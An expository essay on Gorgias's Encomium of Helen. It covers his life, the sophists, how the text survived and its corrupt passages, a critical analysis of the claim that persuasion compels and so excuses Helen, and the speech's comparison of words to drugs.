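# Gorgias's Encomium of Helen and the view of speech as an irresistible drug

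## Gorgias, Helen and the speech in her defence

The *Encomium of Helen* is a short Greek speech of the late fifth century BC by Gorgias of Leontini, a Sicilian who taught public speaking for a living. An encomium is a speech of praise, and this one praises Helen of Troy, whom many Greeks blamed for the Trojan War because she left her husband for a foreign prince. Gorgias argues that she deserves no blame, whatever made her go. One possibility he considers is that the prince talked her into it, and in discussing this he describes what speech does to a mind. Dimos Spatharas's *Gorgias* (2001), an edition of the surviving works with a commentary, counts the passage among the earliest theoretical treatments of the subject.

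### A teacher of speaking

The only firm date in Gorgias's life is 427 BC, when he led an embassy from Leontini to Athens. Scholars estimate his other dates from it, as Michel Narcy explains in an article quoted in the Perseus Catalog's *Gorgias of Leontini*. Cities gave such missions to older men, and the ancient sources agree that he reached a hundred, which puts his birth around 485 or 480 and his death around 380 or a little later. Spatharas accepts the long life but distrusts much of what ancient biographers added, including several of the famous pupils, because they liked to link well-known men in chains of teachers and students. Gorgias did have a brother, Herodicus, who practised medicine, and this may help explain why he came to think about speech in medical terms.

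Gorgias was a sophist. The word once meant a sage or an expert of any kind, but during the fifth century Greeks came to use it for a new sort of professional, who travelled from city to city and taught for a fee. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Sophists* (2011), sophists taught a wide range of subjects, with an emphasis on public speaking and getting on in life. They had no organisation or common doctrine. Prodicus of Ceos charged one drachma for a lecture on language, about a day's wage for a skilled craftsman, and fifty for a full course. In one of Plato's dialogues, Hippias of Elis boasts of having made more than 15,000 drachmas on a single visit to Sicily. Gorgias specialised in persuasion. According to Meno, a pupil of his who appears in Plato, he made fun of other sophists for offering to teach excellence of character.

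The demand came from the way Greek democracies, especially Athens, worked. Athenian citizens met in an assembly to debate and vote on war, treaties and money. Juries of several hundred citizens decided lawsuits by vote, without instruction from a judge, after each party had spoken for himself. A man could lose his property or his life to an opponent who spoke better, and a politician who spoke badly had little influence.

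The embassy of 427 is the usual illustration, and later sources describe it more colourfully. Thucydides, who lived through these events, does not mention Gorgias or any other orator in his account of it. In his *History of the Peloponnesian War* (trans. 1919), Leontini is at war with Syracuse, most of the neighbouring cities have taken sides, and the Leontines and their allies send to Athens for help. Late in the summer Athens sends twenty ships. Thucydides gives the Athenians motives of their own, which were to keep Sicilian grain from reaching their enemies in the Peloponnese and to find out whether they could bring the island under their control. Plato, who was born at about that time, has Socrates say in the *Hippias Major* that the Leontines chose Gorgias as their ablest man, that people generally thought he spoke excellently in the assembly, and that he also took a lot of money out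 of Athens by giving displays and teaching the young.

The famous version comes from Diodorus Siculus, who wrote some four centuries afterwards. *Plato on "Therapy" and "Flattery"*, an essay on Plato's picture of rhetoric, quotes the passage, in which Gorgias amazes the Athenians with the novelty of his speech and wins them over to the alliance. Diodorus adds that each pupil paid Gorgias a hundred minas, or 10,000 drachmas, which is two hundred times the price of Prodicus's full course. That fee is hard to reconcile with Isocrates, a younger contemporary who used Gorgias as an example to show that sophists did not make fortunes. Gorgias did have a golden statue at Delphi, though, and Pausanias, a travel writer of the Roman period, believed that he had put it up himself. Diodorus's account should therefore be treated with caution. Leontini trusted its safety to its best speaker and Athens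 sent ships, but nobody can now tell whether it would have sent them for a less impressive one.

### Helen and her accusers

Helen was the daughter of Zeus and a mortal woman, Leda, and the wife of Menelaus, king of Sparta. Paris, a prince of Troy whom Gorgias calls by his other name, Alexander, had judged a beauty contest among three goddesses. Aphrodite won after promising him Helen, the most beautiful woman in the world. He came to Sparta as Menelaus's guest and sailed away with Helen. The Greek kings raised a fleet to get her back, besieged Troy for ten years and destroyed it.

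The tellers of the story never agreed on whether Helen left with Paris willingly. The harshest of them treated her name as an omen. In his tragedy *Agamemnon* (458 BC), Aeschylus plays on its likeness to a Greek verb for seizing and destroying, and calls her a destroyer of ships, men and cities. Gorgias alludes to such attacks near the start of the speech, where he complains that the poets are unanimous against her and that her name has become a byword for disaster. Spatharas points out that the complaint is untrue. In the *Iliad*, Priam, the king of Troy, tells Helen that he blames the gods and not her, and the poet Stesichorus wrote that she never went to Troy. Gorgias presumably knew this, but his defence needed a strong accusation to answer, so he presented the poets as unanimous.

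Helen also suited Gorgias because nobody disputed what she had done. In his other complete speech, the *Defence of Palamedes*, the hero Palamedes answers a charge of treason by arguing that he could not have committed it and had no motive to. Helen did sail to Troy, so her defender can only argue about whether she was responsible. Gorgias also leaves out nearly all the particulars that a real advocate would use, such as what Paris said, where Menelaus was, and whether she tried to come back. Spatharas observes that the reasoning is so loosely tied to her case that much of it would fit many others. If the argument about persuasion clears Helen, it also clears many other people, which is why the speech has kept readers who do not much care about the legend.

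### The text

The speech has fewer than two thousand words in the English version that Rosamond Kent Sprague edited, *Gorgias' Encomium of Helen* (1972), and takes perhaps a quarter of an hour to read aloud. Editors divide it into 21 numbered sections. Gorgias begins by listing what best suits each thing (manpower for a city, beauty for a body, wisdom for a soul, truth for a speech) and announces that he will free Helen from blame by reasoning. He praises her birth, her beauty and the great men who courted her. He declines to tell the story of the elopement, saying that people take no pleasure in hearing what they already know. He then names four possible causes of her voyage: the gods or fate, physical force, speech, and love. He defends her under each. At the end he says he has done what he set out to do and, in the last word, calls the speech his own plaything.

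Gorgias gives about one section each to the gods and physical force, five to love, and seven to speech, a third of the work. Isocrates, who later wrote a *Helen* himself, complained that Gorgias had promised an encomium and delivered a defence. The complaint is fair but incomplete, because Gorgias spends a good part of it discussing poetry, spells, courtroom speeches and the arguments of philosophers rather than Helen.

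Gorgias writes in matched pairs of clauses, often equal in length and often rhyming. Sprague's translation tries to keep the effect: Helen acted "by force reduced or by words seduced or by love possessed". According to Spatharas, no other known Greek prose writer repeats words and sounds so much. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gorgias (483—375 B.C.E.)* connects the rhyme with a belief that the orator leads his listeners in a kind of group incantation. If that is right, Gorgias was using on his audience some of the same means whose power he describes to them.

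The *Helen* may have been a model speech for pupils, a display piece to attract customers, or both. Gorgias taught by giving pupils speeches to learn by heart, according to Aristotle. Aristotle thought little of this method, and compared it to promising to teach someone how to prevent sore feet, then offering him a choice of shoes without teaching him to make them.

The date of the speech is a guess. Teaching notes from Middle Tennessee State University give 414 BC with a question mark. Some scholars have tried to date it by comparing it with Euripides's *Trojan Women*, staged in 415, in which Helen defends herself before Menelaus with some similar arguments. This requires knowing which writer had the other in mind. Spatharas thinks these attempts show only how fragile such reasoning is, since there is no outside evidence to check it against.

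How the text survived affects what we can say Gorgias claimed. MacDowell's *Gorgias, Alkidamas, and the Cripps and Palatine Manuscripts* (1961) traced the modern text back to two medieval manuscripts, one now in London and the other in Heidelberg. The older dates from the twelfth century, some fifteen hundred years after Gorgias. Francesco Donadi, whose critical edition is reviewed in *Gorgias. Helenae encomium* (2017), examined all 38 surviving copies and concluded that they are related in a more complicated way than MacDowell proposed. The Greek is corrupt in many places, and ancient authors hardly ever quoted the speech, so editors have little evidence for correcting it. Some editors, knowing that Gorgias liked matched clauses, added words to make the clauses match, and these additions have been hard to remove since the speech was first printed, at Venice in 1513.

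In one damaged sentence, in section 12, Gorgias compares persuasion with necessity. In Sprague's version, persuasion has the form of necessity but not the same power, whereas in the rendering Spatharas gives, it does not look like compulsion but does have the same power. The second fits the surrounding argument much better, since Gorgias goes straight on to treat the persuader as having used constraint.

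### Persuasion and force

Several key words in the argument have no exact English match. *Logos* means speech, but also an argument, an account, or the reasoning in it, and Gorgias uses it in all these senses. The word does not separate smooth talk from good argument, as an English reader tends to. *Psychē* is the soul or mind, whatever in a person feels fear and pity, holds beliefs and makes decisions. Speech acts on the *psychē*, which mostly contains *doxa*, opinion or belief as opposed to knowledge. People fall back on *doxa* when they cannot remember the past, see the present clearly or foresee the future, and Gorgias thinks most people are in that position on most subjects.

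*Pharmakon* means a drug, whether medicine or poison, and in the speech Gorgias compares words to drugs of both kinds. *Anankē* means necessity or compulsion, anything that leaves a person no choice, from a captor's chains to a decree of fate. It was a recognised excuse, and a man who had acted under *anankē* could expect pity instead of blame.

*Peithō* is the Greek word for persuasion. A form of the related verb means both "to be persuaded" and "to obey", so a Greek speaker could move from one meaning to the other without noticing. Peithō was also a goddess. The poet Hesiod made her a daughter of Ocean, but Sappho made her a daughter of Aphrodite, and Greeks generally pictured her with Aphrodite, at weddings and seductions. Vase painters put the two of them beside Helen. At Athens they shared a cult on the slope of the Acropolis, which by tradition Theseus founded after he united the scattered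 communities of Attica into one city. Peithō therefore presided over a statesman's speech as well as a lover's coaxing. Aeschylus shows both sides of her. At the end of his *Eumenides*, Athena thanks Persuasion for helping her to calm the Furies, while in the *Agamemnon* Persuasion is the child of Ruin and drives Paris to his crime.

Greeks contrasted persuasion with force, *bia*. Free citizens used persuasion on one another, while force was for enemies, slaves and the subjects of tyrants. In Herodotus's history of the Persian Wars, the Athenian commander Themistocles demands money from the islanders of Andros and warns them that he has brought two great gods with him, Persuasion and Compulsion. The Andrians reply that they have two gods who never leave the island, Poverty and Helplessness, and they do not pay. The threat makes sense only if persuasion and compulsion are different, because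 Themistocles means that he will ask first and use force if asking fails.

Gorgias argues that Helen is blameless whether Paris took her by force or persuaded her. Even her accusers would have to pity her as a victim if he had used force, but they would condemn her as a faithless wife if she had listened to him and agreed to go. Gorgias claims that speech can constrain the soul as surely as a stronger body constrains a weaker one, so a person who is persuaded is no freer to refuse than a person taken by force. Paris therefore wronged Helen even if he only talked her into leaving Sparta.

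## The argument that a persuaded person bears no blame

Gorgias gets to this conclusion by treating persuasion as one of four things that could have sent Helen to Troy, and arguing that she is innocent whichever of them it was. The argument runs from section 6 to section 20, with long digressions on subjects such as poetry, drugs and painting. Without the digressions, Gorgias argues roughly as follows:

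1. Helen went to Troy because the gods or fate willed it, because Paris took her by force, because speech persuaded her, or because she fell in love (section 6).
2. By nature the stronger leads and the weaker follows, and the weaker cannot hinder the stronger (section 6).
3. Each of the four is stronger than Helen. A god is stronger than a human being (section 6), and a violent man is stronger than his captive (section 7). Speech is stronger than a soul that has only opinion to guide it (sections 8, 11 and 12). Love is either a god or an illness, and nobody can fight off either (sections 15 and 19).
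4. Someone whom a stronger power overcomes has suffered something and has done no wrong (section 7).
5. So Helen did no wrong, whichever of the four it was, and she deserves no blame (section 20).

Gorgias states the rule about the stronger and the weaker only once, when he discusses the gods. The idea that a victim does no wrong comes from his discussion of force, where he contrasts Paris, who did terrible things, with Helen, who suffered them. Applying both ideas to all four causes is a reconstruction, but Gorgias invites it by likening the persuader to a man who uses force and by asking how a lesser being could refuse Love if Love is a god.

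Echeñique (2014), in *El Encomio de Helena de Gorgias el Leontino*, describes the defence as four independent arguments for the same conclusion. An objection to the argument about speech therefore does not affect the other three. It still damages the defence as a whole, because Gorgias never says which cause was the real one and so has to clear Helen under all of them.

In the manuscripts, section 6 names only the first three causes, and editors have added the fourth, love. Engler (2025), in *Helen's argumentative coherence and the didactic element of Gorgias' rhetoric*, suspects that Gorgias deliberately held love back because most of his listeners probably thought it was the true explanation and would be waiting for it. Gorgias bases his argument about love on how sight works. We do not choose what things look like, and what we see stamps itself on the soul, so soldiers sometimes run away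 at the sight of an enemy in armour, before anyone has attacked them. If the sight of Paris filled Helen with desire in the same way, she was unlucky.

### From force to speech

Engler thinks that the many modern readers who have treated the passage on speech as a separate essay miss how the defence works. On his account, Gorgias opens with two cases that an ordinary audience would accept, the gods and force, to get his listeners used to the reasoning that coercion removes responsibility. He then applies the same reasoning to speech and love. Gorgias never states this principle, and Engler thinks he did not need to, because it was a respectable common opinion.

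Gorgias names fortune, the gods and necessity together without choosing among them, so the case of the gods could appeal to nearly everyone, from pious listeners brought up on Homer to admirers of the philosophers who explained the world by necessity. But the case is less secure than it looks because, as Engler concedes, Greeks quite often blamed people who had acted under some outside influence.

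The argument from force is much harder to dispute. If a man carries a woman off to his ship, he has wronged her, and nobody would think of punishing her for it. Gorgias dwells on Helen's loss of her country and the people she loved, and says that she deserves pity. His listeners have already agreed to pity a Helen taken by force when he turns to the possibility that she was persuaded by speech.

In section 12, Gorgias asks what prevents us from concluding that speech overcame Helen just as a violent man would have done. He argues that the persuader does the wrong because he is like someone who compels, and that people are mistaken to accuse the woman he persuaded. As Echeñique points out, *logos* is masculine in Greek and *psychē* is feminine, so "he" and "she" in this passage can mean Paris and Helen or speech and the soul. This helps the argument, because a listener could slip from one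 pair to the other without noticing.

Futter (2011), in *Gorgias and the Psychology of Persuasion*, says that Gorgias gives no explicit argument for treating persuasion as force, but surrounds it with words for power and violence that make the audience pity Helen. People who pity her see her as a victim, and then suppose that they reached this conclusion independently. Futter seems right about the effect, although Gorgias's remarks on human ignorance are at least the beginning of an argument.

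Whether persuasion excuses Helen depends largely on why force would. Force may excuse her because she does nothing while Paris moves her body, because she goes against her will, or because she has no alternative. If she listens to Paris and agrees, she cannot plead that she did nothing, because she walks to the ship herself. She can hardly plead that she was unwilling, since Gorgias says that speech makes the soul approve of what is done. She can plead only that she had no alternative once Paris had spoken. The Italian philosopher Guido Calogero, whom Engler quotes, called this the main thing that Gorgias has to prove, and noted that the passage on speech stands exactly in the middle of the work.

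### Why people rely on opinion

An accuser could easily reply that a listener, unlike someone held by a stronger man, can argue with a speech, ask for time to think, or simply not believe it. Gorgias deals with this objection in section 11, where he argues that people rely on opinion because they know so little of the past, the present and the future. If they knew more, he says, speech would not be what it is. But opinion is unreliable, and so is any success that comes from relying on it.

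The Greek of this passage is uncertain too. In the manuscripts, Gorgias says that if people had better knowledge, speech "would not be similarly similar", which makes no sense. Echeñique prints "similarly powerful" instead, and explains that the power of speech then varies with its hearers' ignorance. Spatharas also takes Gorgias to mean that the audience contributes to the effect of a speech.

Gorgias can say that speech is sometimes stronger than a soul because a speaker, though he lacks a captor's physical strength, can make claims that his listener cannot check. Suppose Paris tells Helen that Menelaus will never come after her and that the Trojans will be delighted to have her. She has never seen Troy and cannot see the future, so she can judge these claims only by her opinion of him.

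But the passage also limits what Gorgias can claim. Spatharas stresses that Gorgias writes of most people on most subjects, not everyone. Gorgias also says that knowledge is not easy to come by, not that it is impossible. Some people therefore know enough about some subjects to resist a speaker, and Helen may have been one of them. She knew that she was married and that Paris was her husband's guest. Her accusers blame her for disregarding these facts, which she could know without foreseeing the future or knowing anything about Troy.

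Ignorance also makes people easy to mislead, but not unable to resist persuasion. Someone who realises how little she knows can refuse to decide. Gorgias himself calls opinion an adviser, and people often reject advice.

Gorgias goes on to argue that speech compels the listener, because he wants to clear Helen if she was persuaded at all. He could have pleaded only that Paris deceived her, but that more modest defence would have worked only if Paris had told her something false that affected her decision.

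### The damaged sentence in section 12

Gorgias makes this argument in a sentence that medieval copyists badly corrupted. *Gorgias' Helen*, a translation that leaves the gaps open, renders it in fragments such as "what hymn came", "though not young" and "the mind of Persuasion was able". Otto Immisch, who edited the speech in 1927, wrote that one must either guess or despair.

Most editors have guessed that the sentence compares persuasion with necessity in form and in power, but it is unclear where the "not" belongs. In George Kennedy's translation of Gorgias, the one in Sprague's collection, persuasion has the form of necessity but not its power. The German scholar Hermann Diels proposed nearly the reverse, and Futter accepts his version.

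If Kennedy is right, the compulsion thesis is false. This thesis holds that a persuaded person could not have resisted, and so is in the same position as someone taken by force. In Kennedy's version, persuasion looks like compulsion but falls short of it. Helen might deserve some sympathy for being under heavy pressure, but she could have refused, and her accusers could blame her for not refusing. The rule about the stronger would no longer protect her either, because persuasion might not have been stronger than she was.

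If Diels is right, Gorgias asserts the compulsion thesis outright. Persuasion is just as effective as chains or blows, though it uses neither and, Engler adds, works through pleasant words. Diels's text also gives Gorgias an explanation of why people blame Helen. They judge by appearances, and they see a woman walking freely to a ship.

Diels's version fits the context better, and the textual evidence also favours it. Echeñique puts square brackets around the words that editors have supplied by conjecture, and his bracket closes just before "has the same power". *Gorgias' Helen* prints the sentence with gaps but ends it the same way. So does a version by André Laks and Glenn Most that Engler prints, although the rest of it is barely intelligible. The manuscripts therefore appear to contain the words "has the same power" and to offer no support for Kennedy's "not". Spatharas restores the beginning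 of the sentence differently but arrives at the same meaning as Diels.

Another repair, almost as important, affects the same passage, where Kennedy's translation has Helen come under the influence of speech "against her will". The manuscripts have a phrase that would mean "not being young", which editors have changed to a similar-looking word for "unwilling". Spatharas prefers "not willingly", which is closer to the letters in the manuscripts. Some such change is surely right, since Helen's age has nothing to do with the argument. But this leaves no undamaged sentence in which Gorgias explicitly says that a persuaded Helen went unwillingly. In the next sentence he says that speech constrained her soul both to believe what was said and to approve what was done, and a woman who approves of leaving is not unwilling in any ordinary sense.

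### Testing the argument

Even with Diels's text, the reasoning has several gaps. Gorgias lists the possible causes and clears Helen under each, which works only if the list is complete. He leaves out the possibility her accusers had in mind, that she thought it over and decided to go. He also in effect settles the question by the way he words the list. Engler observes that Gorgias uses one passive verb after another for Helen, so that she never appears to act on purpose.

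Gorgias knew that people act for reasons. In his *Palamedes*, in a line that Spatharas quotes, the hero says that everyone does everything either to gain something or to avoid a loss. Helen could have gone to Troy for gain. In Euripides's *Trojan Women*, Hecuba, the queen of Troy, accuses her of going for Trojan gold.

Gorgias has a possible answer in section 18, where he says that sight engraves in people a love and desire for many objects as well as bodies. Gold could be one of these objects. If love covers every desire, the list is complete or close to it, but the defence also clears a thief who sees a purse and takes it. Aristotle later refused to count desire as compulsion, perhaps with this speech in mind.

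The causes could also have worked together. Helen might have left partly because of Paris's looks and partly because of his promises, with neither overpowering her. Gorgias clears her only on the assumption that one of them did. In the usual text of section 19, he himself says that she came to Troy caught by fate and also constrained by love. Echeñique thinks this combination would be absurd after a list of separate alternatives, and reads "soul" for "fate", a difference of one letter in Greek.

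Gorgias also assumes that only one party can be to blame. On his account, if a god caused the voyage or Paris persuaded Helen to make it, then the god or Paris is responsible and she is not. The assumption is reasonable if Paris used force, since Helen then contributed nothing. But people who reach a decision together can share the blame for it. If a man talks his friend into a burglary, a court will normally convict them both.

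Greeks of the time knew that responsibility could be hard to assign. When a javelin accidentally killed a man named Epitimus at an athletic contest, the sophist Protagoras is said to have spent a whole day with Pericles, the leading politician in Athens, discussing whether the thrower, the umpires or the javelin was responsible. Engler, who tells the story, accepts that Gorgias leaves out the possibility that Helen was partly responsible. He does not count this as a flaw, because Gorgias was trying to win over an audience, not write a treatise on ethics. That aim explains the omission, but it is still a flaw because Gorgias promised at the start to clear Helen by reasoning.

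Paris causes a further problem, because Gorgias needs him as the wrongdoer both when he uses force and when he uses speech. But Paris had seen Helen, whose beauty, according to section 4, filled a great many men with desire, so if love excuses her, it excuses him too. He can also blame the gods, since in the legend Aphrodite had promised Helen to him. The argument then leaves nobody to blame. Gorgias's refusal to tell the story of the elopement conveniently keeps the question of Paris's guilt from coming up.

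Much of the problem with this argument lies in the word "stronger". We can know beforehand that a god is stronger than a human being, or that a soldier is stronger than the woman he picks up. Gorgias says that gods surpass us in might and intelligence. But the only evidence that Paris's speech was stronger than Helen is that it persuaded her.

Spatharas reports an observation by the classicist Arthur Adkins that helps explain why this is easy to miss. In section 8 Gorgias calls speech a great *dynastēs*, a lord or potentate. The noun is related to the verb "to be able", and Gorgias supports the description by listing things speech can do, such as ending fear and producing joy. Nobody would deny that speech can do these things, so an incautious listener may feel that Gorgias has proved it to be a potentate, whom people have to obey.

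The Greek verb for persuading also makes it easy to move from saying that Helen was persuaded to saying that she could not have resisted. Richard Buxton, in a study of persuasion that Spatharas draws on, explains *peithein* as getting one's way with people so that they acquiesce. If Paris persuaded Helen in this sense, then by definition she gave way, but she may still have been able to resist. Similarly, a runner who wins a race was faster than the others that day, but they might have been able to beat him.

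If "stronger" means irresistible, people overcome by something stronger are plausibly blameless, but Gorgias has not shown that speech is stronger in this sense. If it means only successful, any speech that persuades is stronger by definition, and being weaker no longer excuses anyone.

A middle position is that a speaker might compel a listener by making her lose sight of her alternatives. Spatharas quotes the historian Martin Ostwald, who wrote that necessities, in the Greek sense, compel people only because they see no other workable course of action. But Gorgias would have to show that Paris had this effect on Helen, because if she compared Troy with Sparta and preferred Troy, she was still aware of both alternatives.

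It is possible to state what would make the argument about speech valid. It would need these premises:

- If speech persuades someone to do something, she could not have refused to do it.
- Nobody is to blame for doing what she could not refuse to do, unless she was to blame for getting into that position.
- Helen was not to blame for getting into that position.

It follows from these premises that Helen is blameless if speech persuaded her. The claim that she could not have refused is the compulsion thesis, and it needs evidence about what speech does to people. The principle about blame is the common opinion that Engler finds behind the whole speech, with a qualification that most people would want to add. The claim that Helen was not to blame for her position comes from a footnote in which Futter remarks that the verdict depends on assuming she was not blameworthy for being persuaded in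 this way.

The argument assumes that the persuaded person was not at fault for listening. In the *Odyssey*, nobody who hears the Sirens can keep away from them, but Odysseus has been warned, and he stops his crew's ears with wax. A captain who ignored the same warning would bear some blame, however irresistible the song was. Gorgias does not discuss whether Helen should have been listening to Paris in the first place.

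### A juror who votes to acquit

The compulsion thesis also raises a problem for Gorgias's own speech, which is really a defence of Helen, as Isocrates complained. If Helen were on trial in Athens, a juror who had always thought her guilty might hear the speech, change his mind and vote to acquit her. It would then be unclear whether he had judged the case or Gorgias had overpowered him.

According to section 12, speech constrains any soul it persuades. Gorgias's speech has persuaded the juror, so Gorgias has overpowered him. Futter remarks that a hearer who comes to believe in Helen's innocence goes through the same process she did. The juror therefore deserves neither credit for a correct verdict nor blame for a wrong one. But Gorgias has wronged him, because a persuader does wrong just as a man who uses force does.

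Engler asks whether Gorgias is forcing his audience and treating them unjustly. He answers that all persuasion involves some violence, in the sense that a speaker presses people to change their opinions. That may be true, but violence this mild would not excuse Helen for leaving her husband.

The juror may be right about Helen, but his vote is not evidence that he is. In section 13, Gorgias mentions a speech that sways a great crowd because it is skilfully written, although it is not true. Spatharas notes that the crowd could be a jury, since Plato uses the same word for juries. If speech affects jurors like this, this juror might have cast the same vote after hearing a bad argument.

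If Kennedy has translated the beginning of section 11 correctly, Gorgias also undermines his own case by saying that all who persuade people do so "by molding a false argument". If he has persuaded the juror, then his own argument is false. Spatharas instead reads the sentence as an exclamation about how many people have persuaded how many others by making up a false speech. This reading allows some persuaders to be honest, as Gorgias himself needs to be.

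The juror would probably protest that nobody overpowered him. He listened to the four cases, tried to think of a fifth, failed, and concluded that Helen was innocent. If that counts as judging, then Paris may have persuaded Helen in the same way. The prosecutor can say that she listened to his offer, thought about it and judged that she would rather accept. To answer the prosecutor, Gorgias would have to show that Paris's speech was of the overpowering kind, which would mean discussing what Paris said, and he has told the jury none of it.

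Gorgias might reply that there is no difference, because good reasoning also compels people. Someone who follows a proof cannot help accepting its conclusion. Futter, developing a suggestion of Calogero's, thinks Gorgias may have explained the force of logical argument and of poetry by the same mechanism. The juror could then have both judged the case and been compelled. But nobody pities a person for being unable to disbelieve a proof, or thinks that whoever gave the proof has wronged him, so Helen was not a victim if she was compelled only in this sense.

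Futter also separates two things that English speakers call persuasion: belief-persuasion, which is coming to think that something is so, and action-persuasion, which is coming to do something. He suggests that speech may compel the belief while the action that follows remains voluntary. This fits the juror well, since he cannot help thinking Helen innocent but votes freely, but it does not clear Helen. Even if she could not help believing that she would be happy in Troy, she still boarded the ship voluntarily, and her accusers blame her for doing so. Gorgias may have seen this problem, because he says that speech constrains the soul to approve what is done as well as to believe what is said, but he gives no separate argument for the claim about approval.

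Gorgias does not extend the excuse to Helen's accusers either. In section 2 he calls them liars and says he will end their ignorance. Yet they presumably got their low opinion of her from poetry, which is one of his main examples of speech that works on the soul. In *Gorgias' Helen* he even describes them as people who have listened to Homer. By his own argument, the poets compelled them to think this, and he is wrong to blame them.

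## How speech is said to act on the soul like a drug

The poets could have compelled Helen's accusers only if speech affects people in the way Gorgias claims. He describes its effects in sections 8 to 10 and 13 to 14, mostly by comparing speech to a ruler, a spell, a stamp and a drug. He uses much of the same language in sections 15 to 19 to explain how sight can cause fear and love, so the two accounts help to explain each other.

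### The lord with a tiny body

Gorgias calls speech "a powerful lord" that accomplishes the most divine works "by the smallest and most invisible body". It can stop fear, remove pain, produce joy and increase pity. Spatharas pictures this lord as a small, unimpressive ruler who turns out to be extremely threatening. The image also suits Helen's defence, because her accusers could not have seen such a ruler at work.

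Gorgias does not say what this body is. In *Dusza, ciało i potęga słowa w Pochwale Heleny Gorgiasza*, a Polish article on soul and body in the speech, Łapiński (2025) suggests that it may be invisible particles or simply the tongue. Particles seem likelier, since a tongue is visible. Futter, following the classicist Charles Segal, thinks that Gorgias may be alluding to Empedocles, a Sicilian philosopher who explained perception by streams of fine matter that flow from objects and enter the sense organs through pores. Medical writers used similar language. As Spatharas notes, one of the treatises attributed to the physician Hippocrates gives air the same title of lord, and air is also invisible. So Gorgias may have thought that a speech literally enters its hearers. But he may only be speaking figuratively, as Homer did when he described words as winged without having any theory of particles.

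Gorgias's first evidence for the power of speech is poetry, which he defines as speech with metre. His argument needs this definition because if poetry is a kind of speech, whatever poems do to people is something that speech can do. People who listen to poetry shudder with fear, weep with pity and feel a mournful longing because of the good and bad luck of others. Gorgias says that the soul has an experience of its own through words. Some scholars have thought that he means only tragedy, and that he anticipates Aristotle's theory of it. Spatharas rejects this, because Gorgias says "all poetry" and because epic had the same effect.

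For epic, Spatharas cites Plato's *Ion*. Ion, a professional reciter of Homer, says that his eyes fill with tears when he recites something pitiful and his hair stands on end when he recites something frightening. From the platform he sees his listeners weeping and staring in amazement. He watches them closely because he earns money if they cry and loses it if they laugh.

Gorgias chose a good example, because Ion's listeners weep at Hector's death even though they know it is no misfortune of theirs. Knowing the facts does not protect them. But Gorgias needs more than this for his defence, since Homer only makes the listeners weep and does not make them do anything they would have to excuse. Ion himself is a greater difficulty, because he cries real tears while keeping track of the takings, so some people can evidently still calculate when they feel strongly.

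### Spells, stamps and sight

In section 10, Gorgias says that incantations bring pleasure and drive away pain. When the power of a spell meets the soul's opinion, it enchants the soul, persuades it and changes it by sorcery. His listeners knew spells as a kind of medicine. Spatharas cites a leaf in Plato's *Charmides* that cures people only if they sing a charm while using it, and a line of Sophocles that contrasts chanting with surgery. He also reports that when Homer uses the verb for "enchant" with human victims, they are enchanted by skilful speeches that are usually full of lies.

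The translation of one participle affects how passive the listener seems. Futter has the spell "merging" with opinion, while Brian Donovan's translation, published at Bemidji State University, has it "communicating" with opinion. Oleg Bychkov and Anne Sheppard, in *Greek and Roman Aesthetics*, have it "working together with" the soul's power of judgement. Spatharas does not rule out a sexual image, which would suit the story. If the spell and the opinion work together, the listener contributes to her own enchantment, and a person with different opinions might be safe from it. The Greek word can mean simply "keeping company with", so it does not settle how passive the listener is.

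Gorgias then mentions two arts of sorcery and magic, or perhaps one art with two parts, and speaks of errors of the soul and deceptions of opinion. Spatharas, following MacDowell, thinks he means two arts. Barnes (2022), in *Gorgias on Speech and the Soul*, thinks Gorgias is describing two steps, in which speech deceives opinion and opinion then misleads the soul. Barnes's reading is attractive because it gives the process an order. It also fits the next section, where opinion is the soul's adviser, since a deceived adviser will give bad advice in good faith.

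Barnes finds the same arrangement in the account of sight. A visible thing acts on the eyes, which pass the effect on to the soul, just as speech acts on the soul through opinion. Gorgias even writes of the "eyes of opinion", a phrase Barnes has not found elsewhere in Greek of the period. Gorgias also uses the same verb for both effects, one that means to press a shape into something, as a seal does into wax. In section 13 persuasion stamps the soul as it wishes, and in section 15 the soul takes a stamp from what it sees. In section 17 sight "engraves" images on the mind, and many of the frightening ones remain there. Gorgias adds that the images that remain are like things said.

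Gorgias's best example is soldiers who run from an enemy in armour. The sight disturbs their eyes and, through them, the soul. Fear then drives out their habit of obeying the law and any thought of honour or of what they would gain by winning. Other people lose their presence of mind after seeing dreadful things, and some fall into lasting illness or madness.

The example of the soldiers shows an impression leading to an action, which the example of poetry did not. It also helps answer the objection that Helen knew she was married. The soldiers know the law just as well, but they still run when they see the enemy's armour. If Paris's words affected Helen as the armour affects the soldiers, her knowledge would not have stopped her either.

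But Gorgias says only that men often run, so some stand their ground. Barnes also points out that we cannot choose what things look like, whereas a speaker can put almost anything before a listener's opinion, and he concludes that opinion is especially easy to deceive. That is true, but it also gives the listener a reason to be cautious. Helen could sensibly have doubted what Paris told her, whereas a soldier who sees armour would be foolish to doubt that it is there.

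Barnes admits that much of the process remains obscure, including how speech reaches opinion, how opinion reaches the soul, and what kind of thing each of them is. This is partly because the meaning of *psychē* was changing. The word had meant a smoky substance that drifts away from the body at death, and it was coming to mean the part of a person that perceives, thinks and feels. Gorgias uses it fourteen times in the *Helen* and nowhere else in his surviving works. He was trying out a new idea and may not have had answers to these questions.

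### The comparison with drugs

Gorgias puts his best-known comparison, in section 14, as a proportion, like the statement that 2 is to 4 as 3 is to 6:

speech : the condition of the soul = drugs : the nature of the body

Gorgias says that speech has the same *logos* to the soul as drugs have to the body. *Logos* can mean both "speech" and "ratio", a pun that is lost in English. He calls the soul's condition its *taxis*, or arrangement, which suggests that a soul has parts or states that someone could put in or out of order.

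Gorgias claims that speech is related to the soul as drugs are to the body. This does not require him to think that words are chemicals or that the soul is made of flesh, because a proportion can hold between unlike things. He says that different drugs draw different humours out of the body, and that some end illness and others end life. In the same way, some speeches cause pain, some give delight, some frighten, some make their hearers bold, and some drug and bewitch the soul with an evil persuasion. When he says that speeches "drug" the soul, he drops the proportion and speaks as if the soul itself had taken a drug.

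The humours were the fluids of the body. Explore Galen's *Greek Medicine before Galen* describes the theory in the Hippocratic treatise *On the Nature of Man*, which lists four: blood, phlegm, yellow bile and black bile. Other treatises have only two or three, but the idea that health depends on a balance of humours was widespread. A doctor could therefore treat a patient by drawing off the excess fluid, often by making the patient vomit or emptying his bowels.

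The Hippocratic treatise *On Diseases II* gives an idea of how doctors used such drugs. About a third of the 226 prescriptions in its main part are purges. For one illness of the head, the writer tells the doctor to clean out the head, give a drug that cleans downwards, and then, in the right season, have the patient drink whey for seven days, or fewer if he is too weak. For another illness, the writer recommends only a drug that cleans bile downwards. Gorgias's remark that different drugs draw off different humours fits prescriptions like this, which target a particular fluid. He could have learned about such drugs from his brother.

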